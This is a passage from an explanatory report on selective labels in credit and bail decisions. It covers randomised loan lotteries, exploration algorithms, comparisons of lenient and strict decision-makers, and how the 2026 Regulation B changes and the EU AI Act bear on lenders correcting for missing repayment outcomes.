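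Phone-based lenders have since run larger lotteries with much smaller loans. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a Nigerian company that approved 4% of its new applicants whatever their credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent. First loans ranged from about $3 to $36. After three months, people whom the company would otherwise have rejected scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being than similar people outside the lottery, mostly because they were less depressed. Their incomes did not clearly change. In the surveyed sample, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once, but that figure combines people above and below the company's usual cut-off.

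Since April 2018, the Kenyan lender that Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues studied has randomly approved a tiny share of the applicants it would otherwise have rejected. Borrowers who got these loans later reported incomes 21% higher than those of matched applicants the lender had turned down. But the researchers could measure income only when someone applied again, and the lender didn't allow people to reapply until they had repaid. Borrowers who never repaid are therefore missing from the results, which probably makes the loans look more beneficial than they were.

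### Exploring where outcomes are scarce

A uniform lottery gives many loans to people who are very likely to default, and others to kinds of applicant the lender already understands. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a more selective method. Once the lender has enough repayment records for a kind of applicant, it follows its model. Until then, it approves a limited number of these applicants at random, with better odds for people the model rates well and for groups that have few records.

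The method also limits the damage in each round. Let α be the largest share of approved loans that the lender can allow to default, and let α₀ be a lower limit for the loans its model chooses. If the model approves n people, the lottery can approve

n(α − α₀) / (1 − α).

If a lender limits defaults to 15% of all loans and 10% of those its model approves, and the model approves 850 people, the lender can add 50 by lottery. At most 85 of the 850 should default, so even if all 50 lottery borrowers defaulted, there would be 135 defaults among 900 loans, or exactly 15%.

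Keswani and colleagues tested this on records of about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. The version with fairness constraints earned 98% as much as a model trained on a representative sample with every outcome known, compared with 94% for a fairness-constrained model that never explored. The gap in true positive rates between Black and white people averaged 6 percentage points with exploration and 11 without, though both varied widely between runs. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the two approaches performed almost identically. The advantage of exploring is modest in these tests, and predicting income is only a rough substitute for predicting repayment.

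A lender or employer can also explore without a lottery, by giving people the benefit of the doubt when its estimate about them is uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to a large American company's choice of whom to interview for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company learns whether applicants are good enough to hire only by interviewing them. The paper's algorithm ranks applicants by how high their chance of being hired could plausibly be. An applicant whose chance is estimated at 20% but could plausibly be 40% would rank above one whose chance is almost certainly 30%.

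They compared it with the company's recruiters and with a conventional algorithm that picks the highest estimates. Both algorithms were retrained on the results of their own selections.

| Who selects applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
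| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The conventional algorithm selected stronger applicants than the recruiters did, but less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring algorithm selected applicants who were slightly weaker than the conventional algorithm's but still stronger than the recruiters'. It selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the conventional algorithm did, because the company had less information about applicants like them. A version without access to race, ethnicity or sex also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

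Neither algorithm was used in the company's hiring, so Li and colleagues estimated the hire rates by reweighting past interviews. This works only if the recruiters knew nothing useful about applicants that was missing from the data. That is plausible here, since the recruiters saw little beyond the résumé and had not met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and people selected by stricter recruiters were no more likely to get the job. If the recruiters had known something useful that the data lacked, the stricter ones' selections should have been hired more often. A more serious weakness is that the outcome is the company's own decision to hire, which may be biased.

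### Using lenient decision-makers in place of a lottery

A court can hardly release defendants by lottery, but it may assign them to judges almost at random. If some judges release more people than others, researchers can observe outcomes under the lenient judges for defendants whom the stricter ones would have detained.

The same would be true of loan officers. Suppose the lender randomly assigns members of group B to three officers with bars of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

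| Officer | Share of applicants approved | Repayment rate of those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 85% |
| Moderate | 50% | 75% |
| Lenient | 70% | 65% |
| Hypothetical officer who approves everyone | 100% | 50%, by extrapolation |

Each extra 10 percentage points of approvals lowers the repayment rate by 5 points. Extending that line to an officer who approves everyone gives a repayment rate of 50%, which is B's true base rate. The method allows for officers' private information because random assignment gives every officer the same mix of applicants on average, even in traits the files do not record.

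The extrapolation in the last step still depends on the assumed shape of the line. If none of the 30% of applicants whom every officer rejects would have repaid, the true base rate would be 45.5%, but the three officers' records would not change. The extrapolation is safer when the most lenient decision-makers approve nearly everyone.

Arnold and colleagues used this method on 567,687 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Courts assigned the cases to 265 judges by a rotating schedule, and some judges released at least 85% of defendants. Overall, judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning that a released defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested again.

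They first trained a conventional model on released defendants, using 12 characteristics such as age, current charge and past convictions, but not race. A higher score here means higher risk, unlike in the credit scores discussed so far. Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points higher on average than white defendants with the same misconduct potential (whether they would commit misconduct if released).

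Arnold and colleagues then estimated what the model would have learned from everyone's outcomes. This correction for selection cut the model's squared error by about 12.5%, but the racial disparity rose slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.7. Most of the disparity came from the inputs. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, for example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction, perhaps because of biased policing or prosecution. Such a conviction raises the model's risk score, so Black defendants would get higher scores even if the model had learned from every outcome.

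To remove the disparity, the researchers subtracted from each input the average racial difference that remained among people with the same misconduct potential. This brought the gap to zero with very little loss of accuracy. When they made the adjustment using only released defendants, without correcting for selection, a gap of about 0.2 points remained, small enough to be due to chance.

### How much selection matters

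For bail in New York, selection did far more harm to accuracy than to equal treatment. A gap between groups in a lender's scores may likewise have a cause other than past approval decisions. Equally creditworthy people may have different files, as when one group has fewer past loans on record, and approving applicants by lottery would not change that. Knowing every outcome would make the lender's model more accurate, but it could still score creditworthy members of one group lower.

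New York is also a mild case. Judges released 72% of defendants, so most outcomes were recorded, and the release rates for the two groups were fairly close. By contrast, LendingClub issued loans with known outcomes to only about 14% of its applicants in 2012. The New York model was also group-blind, which spreads selection errors across both groups. And the researchers compared average scores rather than fairness-adjusted thresholds, where selection alone can create a gap.

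The estimate of 2.7 points is also imprecise. Its standard error is one point, and it depends on how the researchers extrapolated to full release. A straight line gives 2.1 points and a quadratic curve gives 4.2. The data are consistent with selection having hidden some of the disparity, but they do not suggest that selection created much of it.

### Harm to borrowers, unequal treatment and automated lenders

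The lottery in the running example would lead to about 388 defaults among 550 borrowers. Lenders can absorb these losses more easily than borrowers can. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* notes that digital lenders typically refuse further credit to people who default, even though many default because of temporary shocks. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found that access to digital loans did not harm financial well-being on average, but most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees. The favourable averages from South Africa and Nigeria also do not rule out serious harm to the minority who defaulted.

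A lender could reduce the harm by keeping lottery loans small, waiving late fees or not reporting defaults to credit bureaus. But gentler terms may change how people repay, and the lottery would then no longer show how rejected applicants would handle an ordinary loan. Excluding people who are almost certain to default protects them and loses less information, provided that the lender has good evidence that they would default. If its only evidence is a model trained on people it approved, the exclusion may prevent the lender from discovering the model's mistakes.

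Another objection is that a lottery treats people with identical files differently. One defence is that nobody loses a loan. The South African lender ran its lottery only among people it had already decided to reject, and still made an offer to everyone who met its usual standard. Ordinary lending can also be arbitrary, since the decision may depend on which officer reads the file. This defence is strongest for applicants about whom the lender is uncertain. It is weaker on consent, because neither the South African nor the Kenyan lender told applicants that chance had played a part.

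Comparing lenient and strict officers avoids these problems because it uses decisions that would have happened anyway. But a lender whose software makes every decision has no officers to compare. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such a lender could instead use events such as policy or price changes that are unrelated to applicants' risk. If a lender lowered its threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 for a few months, it would learn about applicants in that range, but not about anyone below it. Comparing officers has the same limitation when they all follow the same minimum, such as LendingClub's credit score of 660.

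A lottery may be the only source of evidence about applicants below such a minimum, and automated lenders are well placed to run one. The Kenyan company draws applicants with a standard random number generator, and its software is unlikely to refuse those drawn, whereas the South African branch staff did refuse applicants who had been drawn.

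## What lending law requires and forbids

Several of the corrections described above work only if the lender knows each applicant's group and treats the groups differently. American law largely forbids this for race and sex, even when the lender is trying to undo earlier discrimination.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Two federal statutes govern discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, and its protected traits include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages, and also protects disabled people and families with children.

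Disparate treatment means basing a credit decision on a protected trait. If groups A and B were men and women, the old thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 would be disparate treatment, and so would any separate thresholds a lender adopted to correct for them. Using a score that includes race or sex is also disparate treatment. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, allows a scoring system to include age if it does not count against elderly applicants, but no other protected trait. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) keeps this restriction.

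Disparate impact means that a rule makes no mention of a protected trait but harms one group disproportionately without good reason. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, set out the three steps of a typical case:

1. The plaintiff shows that the rule disadvantages a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the rule serves a legitimate business need, usually by helping to predict repayment.
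3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory rule would meet the same need.

An unadjusted model can fail the first step even if it is accurate. With a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, a lender would approve 40% of group A but only 25% of group C, whose members are less creditworthy on average. It could equalise the approval rates by lowering C's threshold to 0.48, but that would be disparate treatment. Its remaining options are to defend the score as a good predictor or find a group-blind model with a smaller gap in approval rates.

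Both options depend on measuring accuracy. Coston and colleagues found that tests on approved applicants can overstate the accuracy of models trained only on funded loans. A lender relying on such tests could wrongly conclude that every less discriminatory model performs worse.

### Where disparate impact stands now

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB (2025) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B that November. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without substantial changes.

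The CFPB published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. Section 1002.6(a) now states that "the Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". According to the official commentary, a lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people with a protected trait.

| Law | Credit it covers | Disparate impact |
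|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Regulation B has excluded it since 21 July 2026 |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other housing credit | The Supreme Court recognised it in 2015 |
| State laws | Varies | The CFPB's rule does not change them |

The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business loans, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Federal enforcement has also narrowed. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in its fair-lending work, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had ended such enforcement as well.

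The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit. The Mortgage Bankers Association, meanwhile, has sued to block a New Jersey rule that recognises disparate impact. It argues that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

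The argument over ECOA is about its wording. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision relied heavily on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB argues that this phrase concerns effects and that ECOA has no similar wording. Critics reply that the Court also applied its ruling to the Fair Housing Act's section on property lending, which lacks the phrase and resembles ECOA. The CFPB answers that this section exempts appraisers in a way that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination.

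Critics have stronger support in the law's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA said that courts "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB acknowledges the report but gives more weight to the words Congress enacted. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that it does, with little analysis, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Courts have the final say on what a statute means, so they could still reject the CFPB's reading.

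### Which corrections a lender may use

Regulation B does not discuss most of the corrections by name, but its general rules suggest how they would fare.

| Correction | Use of race or sex | Likely position under ECOA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, or a score that includes race or sex | Helps decide each application | Disparate treatment |
| Lottery with better odds for groups that have few records | Helps decide each application | Disparate treatment |
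| Lottery with the same odds for every rejected applicant | None | Allowed, subject to other lending rules |
| Reweighting or reject inference based only on recorded financial features | None | Allowed |
| Training weights that depend on race or sex | Affects the model, but not how it treats two identical files | Unclear |
| Choosing the group-blind model with the smallest gap | Used only to compare models | Unclear |

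It is unclear whether the law allows the last two methods. Regulation B bars race and sex as variables in a score, and neither method uses them that way. But lenders may collect some of this information only to test their own compliance, and may not consider it when evaluating creditworthiness. The CFPB also worries that lenders trying to avoid disparities will balance outcomes by race, which it thinks may be unconstitutional. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' group membership to check for discrimination, as the auditors of the online loan platform did. The CFPB declined to add this to the rule.

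A lottery that favours groups with few records might once have qualified as a "special purpose credit program". These programmes serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders could define eligibility by race or sex if they met certain conditions. Since July 2026, Regulation B has barred them from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

Caro and colleagues note that credit-card issuers must consider whether an applicant can afford the required payments, so a lender that approved people by lottery alone, even with equal odds, would break the rules. It could hold the lottery among applicants who pass an affordability check, but it would learn nothing about how the others would have repaid.

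### What Regulation B requires of the data

Regulation B comes closest to addressing selective labels in its definition of an "empirically derived" scoring system. Such a system must be based on data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonable recent period. The definition refers to applicants rather than borrowers but does not specify how a lender should classify people it rejected. Its purpose is also narrow. A system must meet the definition to use age as a predictive factor, and one that does not is classed as "judgmental" and faces tighter limits on how it can use age.

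The commentary suggests two ways to check that a scoring system still works. A lender can compare delinquency rates at each score level in its loan portfolio, but the portfolio omits everyone it rejected. It can also check whether recent applications differ from those it used to validate the system. The second check includes rejected applicants' files but not how they would have repaid. In the running example, the old policy would pass both checks indefinitely while rejecting 245 creditworthy members of group B for every 1,000 who applied.

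The commentary also permits systems built on data from several lenders. Pooled data can fill some of the gaps if one lender approved the kinds of people another rejected. Each lender must still validate the system on its own data once it has enough.

Federal banking agencies revised their separate guidance on model risk in spring 2026. Burlingham, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles. This approach probably leaves banks considerable freedom in how they handle rejected applicants.

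### Judging models by how well they identify creditworthy people

Caro and colleagues argue that fair-lending enforcement has focused too much on approval rates and interest rates. A common measure, the adverse impact ratio, divides the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. The ratio can be a perfect 1 even when a lender treats one group badly. Suppose a lender approves half of one group using a score that identifies every creditworthy applicant, and half of another by tossing a coin. The approval rates are equal, but half of the second group's creditworthy members get no loan.

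They also want regulators to consider "differential validity", where a lender's decisions match creditworthiness better in one group than in another. Their main measure is the true positive rate. They support this by citing ECOA's stated purpose of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". The CFPB set a regulatory precedent in 2020 when it required the online lender Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy for each group.

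Lenders already want accurate models, but Caro and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A lender bears the loss from a default but not the full social harm of refusing someone creditworthy, and it may earn little by improving its predictions for a small group. They also suggest that a standard based on accuracy could appeal to people who object to balancing outcomes between groups.

But true positive rates depend on the missing outcomes. Caro and colleagues acknowledge this, call estimates of how rejected applicants would have repaid a "necessary step", and leave the method to future work. Until such a method exists, a regulator using lenders' own records could reach the wrong conclusion. The running example shows how, using the thresholds from the earlier section on fairness adjustments.

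| Lending rule for A and B | Adverse impact ratio | True positive rates on the records | Real true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bars, 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.50 | 100% and 100% | 84% and 51% |
| Fairness-adjusted thresholds, 0.573 and 0.769 | 0.54 | 80% and 80% | 67% and 41% |
| One threshold, 0.671 | 1.00 | 65% and 100% | 55% and 55% |

A regulator who compared true positive rates on the records would accept the original bars and the adjusted thresholds but object to the single threshold, the only one of the three rules that treats these identical groups equally. The adverse impact ratio gives the right answer here and requires no repayment data.

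Validity would be a more useful legal standard for lenders that randomly approve some applicants they would otherwise reject. The 1% lottery described earlier would be enough to reveal the gap between A and B under the original policy. A lender without data from random approvals could report a range of possible rates and the assumptions behind it.

### The case for comparing approval rates

Lenders can calculate the adverse impact ratio because they know whom they approved and whom they rejected. But the ratio also reflects real differences in creditworthiness, as it does for groups A and C. This weakness matters less because a low ratio is only the first step in a disparate-impact case, and the lender can still justify its rule.

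Supporters of disparate impact told the CFPB that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decisions. Disparate benefit of the doubt is an example. The loan officers who applied unequal standards may have broken the law, but the analysts who later trained a model on their decisions may not have intended to discriminate. If the model passes on the bias, ECOA as the CFPB now interprets it offers applicants little protection.

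An industry group that supported the change argued that lenders have a strong incentive to find creditworthy borrowers, whatever their demographic group. Selective labels weaken this argument, because a lender that wants to lend to the creditworthy people it has been rejecting may not know who they are.

The CFPB is concerned that lenders afraid of lawsuits will avoid useful new models or manage their approvals by race. This is a serious objection to making equal approval rates a goal. A lender could equalize its rates by approving members of one group indiscriminately, and Caro and colleagues point out that the borrowers who then default would suffer. They recommend weighing approval rates and validity together but acknowledge that improving one can worsen the other.

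### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people the system will assess. A credit model assesses applicants, so there is a good argument that records of approved borrowers alone are not representative enough.

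Article 10 also requires the system's provider to identify gaps in its data and examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially when the system's outputs influence its future inputs, as they do when a lender retrains the system on its own approvals. These duties seem broad enough to cover missing repayment outcomes, but the Act does not mention these outcomes specifically or prescribe a correction. A lender might argue that good results on past borrowers are sufficient.

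None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for this category of high-risk system until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The amendments also added Article 4a, which allows providers to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. In EU data protection law, sensitive data include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for providers of high-risk systems:

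- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The provider must limit re-use of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a could help a European lender discover that its approval rates differ by ethnicity, but ethnicity data cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The requirement to delete this data may also make it harder to check whether a corrected bias returns when the lender retrains its model.
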